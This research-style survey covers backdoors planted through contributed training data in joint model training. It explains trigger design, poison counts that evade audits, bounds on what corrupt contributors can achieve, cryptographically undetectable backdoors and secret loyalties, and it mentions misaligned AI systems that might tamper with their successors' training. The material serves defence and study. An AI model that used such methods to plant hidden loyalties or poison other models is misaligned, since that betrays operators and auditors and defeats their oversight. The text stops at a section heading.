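# Backdoors planted through contributed training data when the training algorithm is public

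## Joint training when each party supplies its own data

Data poisoning means altering some of a machine-learning model's training examples to change what the finished model does. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Researchers usually picture a single company that gathers its training data from strangers on the web. In a narrower case, several parties agree to train one model together. They settle and publish the training procedure in advance and make sure that it runs as agreed, and each party then contributes a share of the data. The question is whether one party can use its share to plant a backdoor that the others neither want nor notice.

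Firms have reasons to train a model jointly, since good data is scarce and each firm holds only some of it. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) describes a group of small companies that pool their email to train a spam filter. One company submits doctored data to learn something about its competitors' email, not to plant a backdoor. But like a backdoor attacker in this setting, it chooses its own data freely, never sees anyone else's, and can query the finished model.

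### How a model gets its behaviour from examples

A model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. For a spam filter, each training example is an email with a label, "spam" or "not spam", which is the answer the model should give. Training begins with random weights. The program takes a small batch of examples, computes the model's answers, measures how far they are from the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this with the next batch, many thousands of times. Nobody writes a rule for what makes an email spam. The weights end up encoding whatever patterns connect emails to labels in the data, including any that somebody put there on purpose.

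A language model learns in the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the token that actually follows is the label.

Chance enters through the starting weights and through the order in which the examples come up. The random numbers that fix both are the seed of the run. Everything else about the procedure (the code, the model's design, settings such as how far each step moves the weights) is something the parties can write down and publish, and a procedure that they all know and that runs as agreed is a public training algorithm. With four parties it amounts to a function:

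$$\theta = \mathrm{Train}(D_1 \cup D_2 \cup D_3 \cup D_4,\ s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the final weights, $s$ is the seed, and $D_i$ is the data from party $i$. Once the parties have published Train and fixed $s$, the weights depend only on the data. Anyone with all the data and enough computers could rerun the training and compare results, provided the parties had also fixed details like the order in which the chips add numbers.

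### What openness and verification can close

A party that wanted to bend the result could try the code, the seed, the weights or the data.

The code is the easiest part to check, because every party can read it before the run. The random seed needs more care. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by manipulating only the choice of random numbers. The parties can prevent this by generating the seed jointly. Each party commits to a secret random number before any are revealed, and the seed is the sum of these numbers, which is random as long as at least one party was honest.

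Somebody with access to the weights could edit them during or after training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider crude edits easy to catch, because weights set to zero are obvious and added noise makes the model's error jump in a way that does not fit the run's logged history. They worry more about an attacker training a poisoned model elsewhere and substituting it for the real one. They propose signing each saved copy of the weights and checking the signatures at every stage. A stricter remedy is verified training, where whoever runs the computers proves to the others that they executed the agreed algorithm, but this requires considerably more computation than the training itself.

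A proof of correct execution shows only that the algorithm ran faithfully on the data the parties supplied, including any poisoned data. Chase and colleagues note that the cryptographic and hardware protections firms use to pool confidential records have no practical way to guarantee that the input data is correct. A checksum can confirm which data a party submitted, which helps trace a fault later, but it cannot show whether that data was poisoned. Confidentiality makes the problem worse because the parties who most need these protections cannot simply read each other's files.

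The remaining attacker is a contributor, a party that supplies part of the training data and controls nothing else. In one respect, a contributor is in a stronger position than the usual attacker, who poisons the public web. Banerjee and Aarne describe web poisoning as "spray and pray", since the attacker cannot know whether the planted text will survive the developer's filters or enter the training set at all. A contributor knows that its data goes in. If the parties filter contributions, the filter is part of the published algorithm, so the contributor can privately test poisoned data against it and train small models on stand-in data until the poison works.

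### Poison in a toy example

Suppose four firms each contribute 1,000 labelled emails to train a shared spam filter. One of them sends bulk advertising and wants the filter to let its own advertisements through. Its trigger rule, the condition that decides which inputs count as triggers, is that the email mentions a heron. (Rules can be more complex, such as requiring that the email also be sent on a Sunday. Some papers call the rule a verifier.) Among its 1,000 emails, the firm includes 20 poisoned examples, which are emails it has chosen or altered to change what the filter learns.

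An attacker could take 20 advertisements, add a heron to each and label them "not spam". These are dirty-label examples, and anyone who opened one would see that the label is wrong. The attacker could instead submit clean-label examples, such as 20 real letters from a birdwatching society that mention herons and are correctly labelled "not spam". Inspecting these would reveal nothing wrong. Both sets push the weights towards treating herons as a sign of innocent mail, but the letters probably have a weaker effect because they have many other features of innocent mail, so the filter can classify them correctly without relying on the heron. An attacker who wants to keep the labels correct therefore has to find a way to make the filter rely on the heron more.

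The poison count in either case is 20, and the poison rate is 20 out of 4,000, or 0.5%. If the firm later sends out 100 advertisements with herons in them and 90 get past the filter, the attack success rate is 90%. If each firm had ten times as much honest mail, the poison count would still be 20 but the poison rate would fall to about 0.05%, and it is not obvious in advance whether the backdoor would weaken or work just as well.

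### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

The usual way to check a model is to hold some examples back from training and count how many the model gets right. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-back applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor: a customer who alters the smallest digits of the requested amount in the right way always gets the loan, and the company can sell that service. Unlike this company, a data contributor doesn't run the training, but the test can miss a backdoor in either case because the held-back examples are unlikely to contain the alteration that triggers it.

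If triggered inputs make up a share $q$ of ordinary inputs, a test on $n$ random inputs contains at least one of them with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For example, if one email in 100,000 is an advertisement with a heron in it, a test on 1,000 emails has about a 1% chance of including one. Misclassifying that email would lower measured accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice. The attacker can lower $q$ by picking a rarer trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, so that the behaviour stays dormant throughout the developer's own testing. They contrast this with a model that leans towards one government's views on everything, which evaluators can find by repeatedly asking it political questions.

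Researchers who plant backdoors on purpose report more than accuracy. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses three measures. Clean accuracy is how often the model behaves normally without the trigger, attack success rate is how often the trigger produces the backdoor behavior, and near-trigger accuracy is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains something similar to the trigger. A careful attacker wants all three to be high. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy.

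### Four parties and 260 billion tokens

Suppose four parties train a language model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of text, and each supplies 65 billion tokens, or about 65 million documents of 1,000 tokens. These totals match the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch, and follow the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. This is a modest case, since frontier models are trained on trillions of tokens.

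Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their 13-billion-parameter model with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. If one of the four parties hid 250 such documents in its share, one in every 260,000 of its documents would be poisoned. An auditor who read 10,000 of that party's documents at random would have about a 4% chance of reading even one poisoned document. Reading the entire share at one document a minute would take one person about 124 years without a break.

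A contributor can also poison far more than this. It controls a quarter of the training set, so its poison rate can be anywhere from about one document in a million to 25%. An attack that needs a lot of poison may therefore be feasible for a party to the agreement, even though a stranger who edits web pages could not carry it out.

### Who would want one

The incentive to plant a backdoor grows with what the model does, and it becomes large if the model writes software, advises officials or helps to build its own successor. A serious attacker would want the model to have a secret loyalty, which Kwon and colleagues (2026) define in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. A model has a secret loyalty when somebody has deliberately made it advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without the knowledge of its operators, auditors and users. The principal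 might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, had already listed hard-to-detect secret loyalties as one way a small group might use AI to seize power.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary by Kwon and colleagues, classifies such loyalties along two dimensions. The first is how widely the loyalty activates, from only in response to a single password to in every conversation. The second is how much freedom the model has, from one fixed act, such as inserting a particular security flaw, to anything it judges would help the principal. An ordinary backdoor is narrow on both dimensions. Banerjee and Aarne think the same poisoning methods might produce either an ordinary backdoor or a broad loyalty, depending mostly on how capable the model is. They are unsure, however, whether poisoning the early, bulk stage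 of training is precise enough to instil a broad loyalty.

Kwon and colleagues offer two signs that the threat is near. Researchers have already trained narrow secret loyalties into openly available models, and auditors who could only query those models failed to tell them from normal ones. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. Neither case involves a data contributor. The researchers controlled the training, and xAI called Grok's habit unintended. The cases are evidence that a model can favour one actor without disclosing it, but they leave open whether a party could cause this by supplying data alone.

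Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the likeliest attackers, followed by insiders and terrorist groups, and they include misaligned AI systems that might tamper with the training of their successors. They mostly discount criminals, because ransomware pays better. In a joint project, an honest government could therefore contribute data that one of its employees, or an AI system it used to prepare the data, had poisoned. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also considers combinations of such attackers. It traces the worst outcome to a secretly loyal model that corrupts the models after it.

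*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that the United States and China already cooperate on some AI development, and that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a more ambitious form of cooperation, in which a coalition of countries that do not fully trust one another would build human-level AI together. Each founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres and hold a piece of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole. These measures would protect the hardware and the finished model, but they would not stop a member from poisoning the training data.

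The same problem turns up in speculation about AI systems that bargain with each other. In *trade or merge?*, a 2008 mailing list post, Dai suggested that two AIs might do better to merge than to trade. They would build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and hand everything over to it. The advantage was that each would have to check the new AI only once, during its construction. This is plausible if the goal is an explicit formula that both can read. If the new AI gets its goals from training examples, checking its construction means checking the examples, and the advantage may disappear. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, three rival AIs design a new one called Consensus-1 to enforce a treaty and, secretly, their own division of outer space. They end up fairly but not entirely confident that the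 deal made it into Consensus-1's goals.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Goldwasser and colleagues complain that without exact definitions, research on hidden backdoors becomes a cat-and-mouse game in which one group announces a detector and the next announces a way past it. A proof can end this cycle because it covers every efficient test, including those nobody has thought of yet. However, it applies to a precisely described attacker and model, and usually assumes that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. It may not hold for a different attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for an attacker who runs the training, so the results do not automatically apply to one who contributes data.

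Souly and colleagues backdoored a 13-billion-parameter model with 250 documents, which shows that such an attack is possible at that size. They also tried 100 documents and failed, but that result is less informative because it applies only to the attack they used. A better-designed attack might need fewer than 250.

Measurements on the public web cover how much of developers' collected text an outsider could alter, and at what cost, but not what a model would learn from the altered text. A contributor who writes its own data can poison it directly, so these measurements matter mainly when a party contributes data copied from the web and unknowingly passes on poison that someone else planted.

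A single successful attack is enough to refute a claim that a filter is safe, but tests can't prove the claim, because a filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested its poisoning attack against eleven data-level defences, including a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked, and the attack survived all of them. Most of the training sets, however, consisted entirely of poisoned data, which a party supplying only a quarter of the data could not arrange.

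## Proofs about how much a minority of contributors can change

Cryptographers have long studied how several parties can generate a random bit together when some of them want it to come out as 1, a problem that resembles joint training. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, adapted the known attacks on such coin tosses to machine learning. They proved that if a trained model sometimes fails in a certain way, a minority of contributors can make that failure more likely, whatever training algorithm the parties use. A later version appeared as *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (2019).

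### The (k, p) model

Each of $m$ parties has its own source of honest data, modeled as a probability distribution. The parties take turns broadcasting training examples, and a fixed procedure turns the whole sequence into a model. At the start, an attacker picks $k$ of the parties and from then on controls what they submit.

The attacker must draw each example a corrupted party submits from a distribution within statistical distance $p$ of the honest one. The statistical distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For example, the attacker could submit an honest example with probability $1-p$ and an example of its own choice otherwise. If $p=1$, it has full control over the corrupted party's examples.

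Suppose that when everyone is honest, the finished model has some bad property with probability $\mu$. The property can be anything a program can check, such as whether a spam filter lets through one particular advertisement. The theorem guarantees an attack that raises the probability to at least

$$\mu^{\,1-pk/m}$$

minus an error that the attacker can make as small as it likes by doing more computation. This holds even for algorithms with built-in defences, because the attacker treats the whole procedure, filters included, as one function from data to model.

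### Choosing among honest examples

The attack uses rejection sampling, which means drawing candidates at random and discarding those that fail a test. If one of the four firms that train a spam filter together is corrupt, it draws a candidate from its honest mail before submitting each email. It then simulates the rest of the training set by sampling from its own and the other firms' distributions, and trains a filter on the completed set. If that filter has the bad property, the firm submits the candidate. Otherwise, it draws a new candidate and simulates the rest of the set again.

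Every email the firm submits this way is real and correctly labeled. The firm changes only how often each kind of email appears in the training data.

The exponent comes from a short argument. An attacker who controlled every example could use rejection sampling to eliminate all the training sets that lead to a good filter, which would make each of the others $1/\mu$ times as likely as before. That $1/\mu$ is a product of factors, one for each position in the sequence, and an attacker who controls only some positions gets only the factors at those positions. If the $k$ corrupt parties are chosen at random, the attacker controls any given position with probability $q = pk/m$, so the geometric mean of the attacker's combined factor over all choices is $(1/\mu)^q$. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so the average probability of failure is at least $\mu \cdot (1/\mu)^q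 = \mu^{1-q}$. At least one choice of parties must do as well as the average, but a choice of parties whose data hardly affects the model may do worse.

### One corrupt party in four

For fully corrupted parties the bound is $\mu^{1-k/m}$. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of an attacker with half the parties, who can raise a probability of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. With four parties, the guaranteed probabilities are:

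| All four honest | One corrupt | Two corrupt | Three corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.106 | 0.224 | 0.473 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.316 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.8 in ten million | 3.2 in 100,000 | 0.0056 |

One corrupt party can roughly double a 5% risk. If its submissions have to stay within distance 0.2 of honest data, it is only guaranteed to raise the risk to 5.8%. Without that limit, it can also multiply a one-in-a-billion risk by about 178, but the result is still negligible.

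Backdoors belong in the bottom row, or below it. A filter trained on honest mail would almost never learn by accident to let through every advertisement that mentions a heron. The theorem covers failures that already happen sometimes, so it doesn't explain backdoors. It doesn't rule them out either, because it gives a minimum for what an attacker can achieve but no maximum.

The 2018 version contains a stronger formula, in which the chance of an error on a chosen test example rises from $\mu$ to at least $\mu + \frac{pk}{m}(1-\mu)$. This would let one party in four raise a one-in-a-billion chance of error to about 25%. The formula can't be right, because a procedure that ignored its data and always returned a correct filter would have $\mu = 0$, and no poison could change that. The proof uses an inequality that actually holds in the opposite direction. The reliable bound is $\mu^{1-pk/m}$.

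### What the attack costs and assumes

Each trial in the rejection sampling is a complete training run. At the start a random continuation ends badly with probability $\mu$, so for its first example the attacker needs about 20 runs on average if $\mu$ is 5%, and a billion if $\mu$ is one in a billion. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the bound, the 2018 proof allows up to

$$\frac{16\ln(2n/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2\mu^2}$$

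trials for each example, where $n$ is the number of examples. For 4,000 emails, a 5% risk and an error of 0.01, that is about 870 million. Most examples would need far fewer, but for a large language model even 20 training runs per document is out of the question.

The attacker must also be able to sample from the other parties' data distributions. In the 2019 version, Mahloujifar and colleagues defend this assumption by comparing it to cryptography, where researchers routinely test encryption schemes against attackers with more access than real ones would have. A firm in the same business could probably imitate its competitors' mail fairly well.

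Timing matters more, because the attacker sees the examples that the parties have shared so far and gets some of its power from reacting to them. For example, if an outcome depends only on whether the parties' contributions add up to an odd or an even number, whoever contributes last decides it. But if everyone submits a sealed contribution at the same moment, nobody can influence it. The guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to a project in which no party sees another's data before committing its own.

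The bound also assumes that the data fully determines the model or that the attacker knows the random seed. If the parties draw the seed after all the data has been submitted, the attacker can still shift the odds of failure, but only to the extent that failure depends on the data rather than the seed.

### Triggers that nobody else uses

When contributors can write their own examples, an attacker benefits from using a signal that is rare in the rest of the data. *Performative Prediction* (2023) presents a theorem by Hardt and colleagues about a group that coordinates to influence a classifier. Each member adds a signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark in an image, and changes the label to one the group has chosen. The theorem shows that even a vanishingly small group succeeds with high probability, provided the signal rarely occurs in everyone else's data.

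In the spam example, suppose the corrupt firm submits 20 heron advertisements labelled "not spam" and the other firms submit only two, both labelled "spam". A learner that goes by label frequencies will classify heron advertisements as "not spam", because 20 of the 22 it has seen carry that label. If the other firms had submitted 400 heron advertisements labelled "spam", the poison would have little effect. The amount of honest mail without herons doesn't affect either result.

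*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) makes such bounds more practical by deriving versions that a group can compute from its own pooled data and the size of the full training set. A contributor could therefore estimate its chances before submitting anything. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the analysis to several groups acting at once, whose success depends on their sizes and on how closely their aims align. Its bounds held for classifiers trained on synthetic and US Census data. In a joint project, the case of several groups would correspond to two corrupt parties that plant different backdoors and may interfere with each other.

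### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked which learning problems allow a backdoor at all. Their attacker takes random examples of one class, adds a trigger that does not change the correct answer, and gives them the wrong label (dirty-label poisoning). The learner chooses from a fixed set of classifiers, picking one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. The attack succeeds only if the learner misclassifies triggered inputs however much clean data it has.

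The answer depends on a quantity called the memorization capacity. Let $h^*$ be the correct classifier, and take $k$ non-overlapping sets of inputs. The learner can memorize these sets on top of $h^*$ if, for every way of assigning one label to each set, it can choose a classifier that gives the sets those labels and still agrees with $h^*$ on ordinary data with probability 1. The memorization capacity is the largest $k$ for which such sets exist.

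If the learner can memorize even one set of triggered inputs in this way, a backdoor attack exists, because some classifier available to the learner labels all the honest data correctly and also gives the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. A learner that minimizes errors on the combined data will end up with this classifier or one that behaves much like it, since any other would get the poisoned examples wrong. Manoj and Blum also proved the converse, that no attack can meet their standard if the capacity for triggered inputs is zero. A capacity of $k$ lets an attacker plant $k$ backdoors at once.

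A linear spam filter is vulnerable if it has inputs that honest mail never uses. Suppose it gives a weight to each of 10,000 words and adds up the weights of the words in an email, but honest mail uses only 9,000 of them. The other 1,000 weights don't affect accuracy on honest mail, so an attacker can set them with poisoned examples. In general, if the inputs have $d$ dimensions and honest data occupies only $s$ of them, the capacity is at least $d-s$. The attacker may not need to know which dimensions are free. When $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, a random direction works as a trigger with high probability, so a contributor who cannot see the others' data can use one.

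A linear classifier is safe if honest data fills the whole region of possible inputs and that region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Any tilt of the dividing plane then puts some honest inputs on the wrong side, so the capacity is zero. Coverage alone doesn't guarantee safety for other classifiers. For example, if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a learner's classifiers might be able to switch their answer up to 10 times across that range when the truth needs only 2 switches. Flipping the answer at a single point takes two switches, so the 8 spare switches give a capacity of at least 4.

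The impossibility proof establishes safety only against backdoored classifiers that agree with the correct one on essentially all honest data. It does not cover a real attacker who might accept misclassifying one honest email in 10,000.

The proof also shows how many poisoned examples are enough. The number is on the order of

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. Clean data does not appear in the formula. The attacker needs a certain count of poisoned examples, and their share of the training set can be tiny, which fits what Souly and colleagues measured in language models. The count itself is discouragingly large. A linear filter with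 10,000 inputs has a VC dimension of about 10,000, so for a backdoor that works 90% of the time the formula gives something like 100,000 poisoned emails, ignoring constants.

### Detecting the poison, and learning in spite of it

A defender who knows what kinds of trigger to expect may be able to detect poison. Manoj and Blum's defender uses adversarial training, which counts an example as correct only if the classifier gives the right answer under every trigger on a list. If the list includes adding a heron, the filter must call correctly labelled advertisements spam even after somebody adds one, but the poisoned examples label advertisements with herons as not spam. No classifier can fit both, so with enough poison the training error stays high and the defender rejects the data. If the error falls, the resulting classifier resists every trigger on the list. Manoj and Blum tried this on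 MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that the error under adversarial training rose with the share of poison.

A defender can sometimes detect the attack with less knowledge. Suppose the defender trains a linear classifier and knows how wide a gap separates the honest classes, and the trigger moves an input by no more than that gap. Once the data contains enough poisoned examples, no linear classifier can separate the classes that widely, so the defender can tell that the data has been poisoned.

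Manoj and Blum then proved that filtering out enough of the poison is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists the backdoor. A good enough filter yields a robust classifier as long as poison makes up no more than a third of the data. A learning algorithm that tolerates poison can serve as a filter when the poison is at most a sixth of the data. If four parties contributed equal shares and one poisoned its entire share, a quarter of the data would be poisoned, which is within the first limit but above the second. Under these assumptions, parties who hope to train safely without finding the poison still face, in principle, the problem of finding it.

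These proofs depend on the defender's list of possible triggers. A defender can describe small changes to an image mathematically, but nobody has a usable list for text, where a trigger might be a word, a topic, a date or a combination of these. Even with a list, finding the classifier with the lowest error under every trigger may take too much computation.

### One poisoned example

Manoj and Blum's capacity determines whether a backdoor is possible, but not how well a particular attack works. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds on a poisoned model's errors when the trigger is a fixed shift added to the input. The attack's success depends on the poison rate, the size and direction of the shift, and the distribution of honest data. For a shift of a given size, the best direction is the one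 in which honest data thins out fastest. If honest data doesn't vary in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger can work, as with the unused words.

Their bound on the backdoor's failures gets looser as the poison rate shrinks, and it is useless when a large training set contains only one poisoned example. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one example can be enough to plant a backdoor. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that the attacker knew all the training data or its exact distribution. For a linear classifier, the new proof assumes the attacker knows only the size of the training set, the learning algorithm and its settings, and limits on how large the inputs and outputs can get. A contributor would know most of these if the training algorithm were public.

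The attacker picks a random direction, which in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to every honest example, and submits a single example that lies very far out along it. Fitting that example changes how the classifier responds to that direction, so the attacker can later trigger the backdoor by pushing an input a long way in the same direction. But for a filter with 10,000 inputs and 4,000 training emails, the theorem's formula requires an example nearly 200 times as large as the largest honest one, and a cap on input size in the published algorithm would block it. Much smaller examples were enough in experiments on seven standard data sets, where the attack reached a 100% success rate with no observable loss of accuracy. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a defender could spot the poison, and they call provably undetectable poisoning an open problem.

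A stronger trigger is not always better, however. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, fixed the strength of the trigger that the attacker uses on the finished model and varied the strength $\alpha$ of the trigger in the training data. For the simplest kind of model they analyse, the backdoor's hold on the model is approximately

$$\frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

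where $A$, $B$ and $C$ do not depend on $\alpha$. This rises to a peak at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model fits them with only a slight adjustment, which is too slight for a weaker trigger to exploit later. The same effect raises accuracy on clean data, so an attack that overshoots also does less visible damage.

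At low poison rates, $C$ is roughly proportional to the poison rate. An attacker with a hundredth as much poison should therefore make the training trigger about ten times as strong. This helps reconcile the result with Peinemann and colleagues' single enormous example.

Flynn and colleagues also confirmed that triggers work best in the directions where honest data varies least. Their honest data fills the whole space, much as in Manoj and Blum's safe example, except that the two classes overlap. The backdoor can still work to some degree, because moving the boundary between the classes in a direction with little variation barely reduces accuracy. The proofs cover only models whose training problem has a single best solution, but the same patterns appeared in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, after the researchers poisoned 5% of its training photographs with a two-by-two-pixel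 mark in one corner.

### How far the proofs reach

Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem applies to neural networks of any size because it treats training as a black box, but it guarantees almost nothing about rare failures. Manoj and Blum point out that their detection result does not automatically extend to deep learning, because the VC dimension cannot explain why large networks do well on new data. Their formula for the number of poisoned examples also depends on the VC dimension, which generally grows with a network's number of parameters. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the formula would give billions of poisoned examples, but 250 documents were enough in practice.

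Large language models plausibly have spare capacity, since they can memorize rare passages while staying fluent on everything else. The theory lacks an account of which of the many possible fits to the data training will find, and how few poisoned examples it takes to steer it to a particular one. Peinemann and colleagues come closest with a version of their result for networks of several layers, but it requires sufficiently wide layers, an idealized form of training, and an attacker who knows how sharply the model's output can change near the poisoned example.

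## Proofs about whether a backdoor planted through data can be hidden

Peinemann and colleagues left open whether an attacker can plant a backdoor with poisoned data and prove that nobody will find it. Cryptographers have proved results of this kind for attackers who rewrite the model, pick its random numbers or edit its weights, none of which a contributor can do. The proofs still matter in a joint project because they define what counts as a hidden backdoor, and because some of their techniques might also work through training examples.

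### What undetectable means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as two programs. One trains a model and also outputs a secret key. The other takes the key and any input, and alters the input slightly so that the model changes its answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the models that come out of this program from the models that come out of honest training. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key. In symbols, every efficient test $A$ must satisfy

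$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

where $\tilde h$ is a backdoored model, $h$ is an honest one, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$ as the key length $n$ grows.

Black-box undetectability covers testers who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box undetectability also covers testers who can read every weight. In either case, the backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honest one, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test that would otherwise tell them apart. Undetectability is defined by comparing models from a backdoored training procedure with models from an "honest" one, so a guarantee means little if nobody would use the honest procedure.

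### A signature checker inside the model

A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can compute for a message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature checker to a finished model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and it overrides the model's answer only if the signature is valid. For the bank's loan model, the message might be the applicant's details, and the signature might sit in digits too small to matter.

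A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to notice any difference from the original. Even someone who reads the weights can't find an input on which the two models disagree. That person can see the signature checker, however, because the construction doesn't hide it, so the backdoor is undetectable only in the black-box sense. The attacker also benefits from what Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability, which means that seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one.

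The method works on any model and needs no training data. It requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network, making it modestly larger, so that further training leaves it unchanged and therefore can't remove the backdoor. But the attacker has to add parts to the model, and anyone who can verify the training run would notice that the agreed algorithm did not produce them.

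### Tampering with only the random numbers

The white-box construction applies to a simpler kind of model, called random Fourier features. The model computes

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

where the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random numbers that never change, and training sets only the $w_i$. Suppose someone adds a vector $k$ to the input. The $i$-th cosine then turns by $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ of a full circle. If that is close to a whole number plus a half for every $i$, every cosine flips its sign, and so does the answer.

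A dishonest trainer picks $k$ first, draws the $g_i$ to fit it, and then runs the agreed algorithm faithfully on honest data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling these $g_i$ from honestly drawn ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which much of modern cryptography relies. The backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

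The backdoor is easy to copy, though, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to get $k$ and use it on every other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a more serious weakness, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as good as those the key provides, so the key's owner has no real advantage.

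Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for networks with many layers that does give its owner an advantage. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix $A$ that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$. The attacker picks a secret vector $z$ of plus and minus ones and draws $A$ so that $Az$ is nearly zero. The attacker can then add $z$ to an input, which changes the input a lot but barely changes what the rest of the network receives. In a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, an ankle boot and its altered version had unusually similar internal representations.

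Even testers with unlimited computing power can't detect this backdoor, up to an error of about $\sqrt{m/n}$, and the attacker's advantage grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$. If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, no test beats guessing by much more than 0.1, and the attacker's advantage is on the order of $2^{100}$ before some much smaller corrections. The backdoor is hidden because honestly generated matrices have such vectors too. Nobody can find them efficiently, and the dishonest trainer knows one only because it chose $z$ before $A$. The proof also requires whole-number inputs and later layers that don't stretch or shrink differences too much.

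Both attacks change only how the trainer draws random numbers, so a jointly drawn seed blocks them. If a published generator expanded a short seed into all the starting weights, even a party that could choose the seed alone would struggle to carry out either attack, because it would have to find a seed that produced suitable weights.

### Editing the weights

Draguns and colleagues (2024) compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. No efficient algorithm can find an input that triggers their backdoor, even with full access to the weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that this is weaker than white-box undetectability. A tester might recognise that the weights contain something odd without being able to trigger the backdoor.

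Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from an ordinary trained image classifier. They shift some weights in its final layers along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates, then add random noise to mask the shift. The trigger is a faint pattern that pushes an image's internal representation along the secret direction, and the altered weights then make the model output the class the attacker wants. Telling this model from a copy with only the noise is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random vectors vary slightly more than expected in one hidden direction. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack success rate was above 93%, and accuracy stayed within 8.5 percentage points of the original. Across all their data sets, three existing detectors had an average advantage over guessing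 of 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

Eggen and colleagues object to the comparison because honest training doesn't produce the noisy copy. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that any sound detector has to accept the noisy copy as clean, because it gives the same answer as the original on every input. Their argument is reasonable for someone who downloads a model from a stranger, but it fails in a joint project whose parties can reproduce the training run, because any noise would make the weights differ from the rerun. Eggen and colleagues' own attack amplifies a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes. They only conjecture that this attack is undetectable, and it would fail in a joint project for the same reason.

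### Defences that don't search the model

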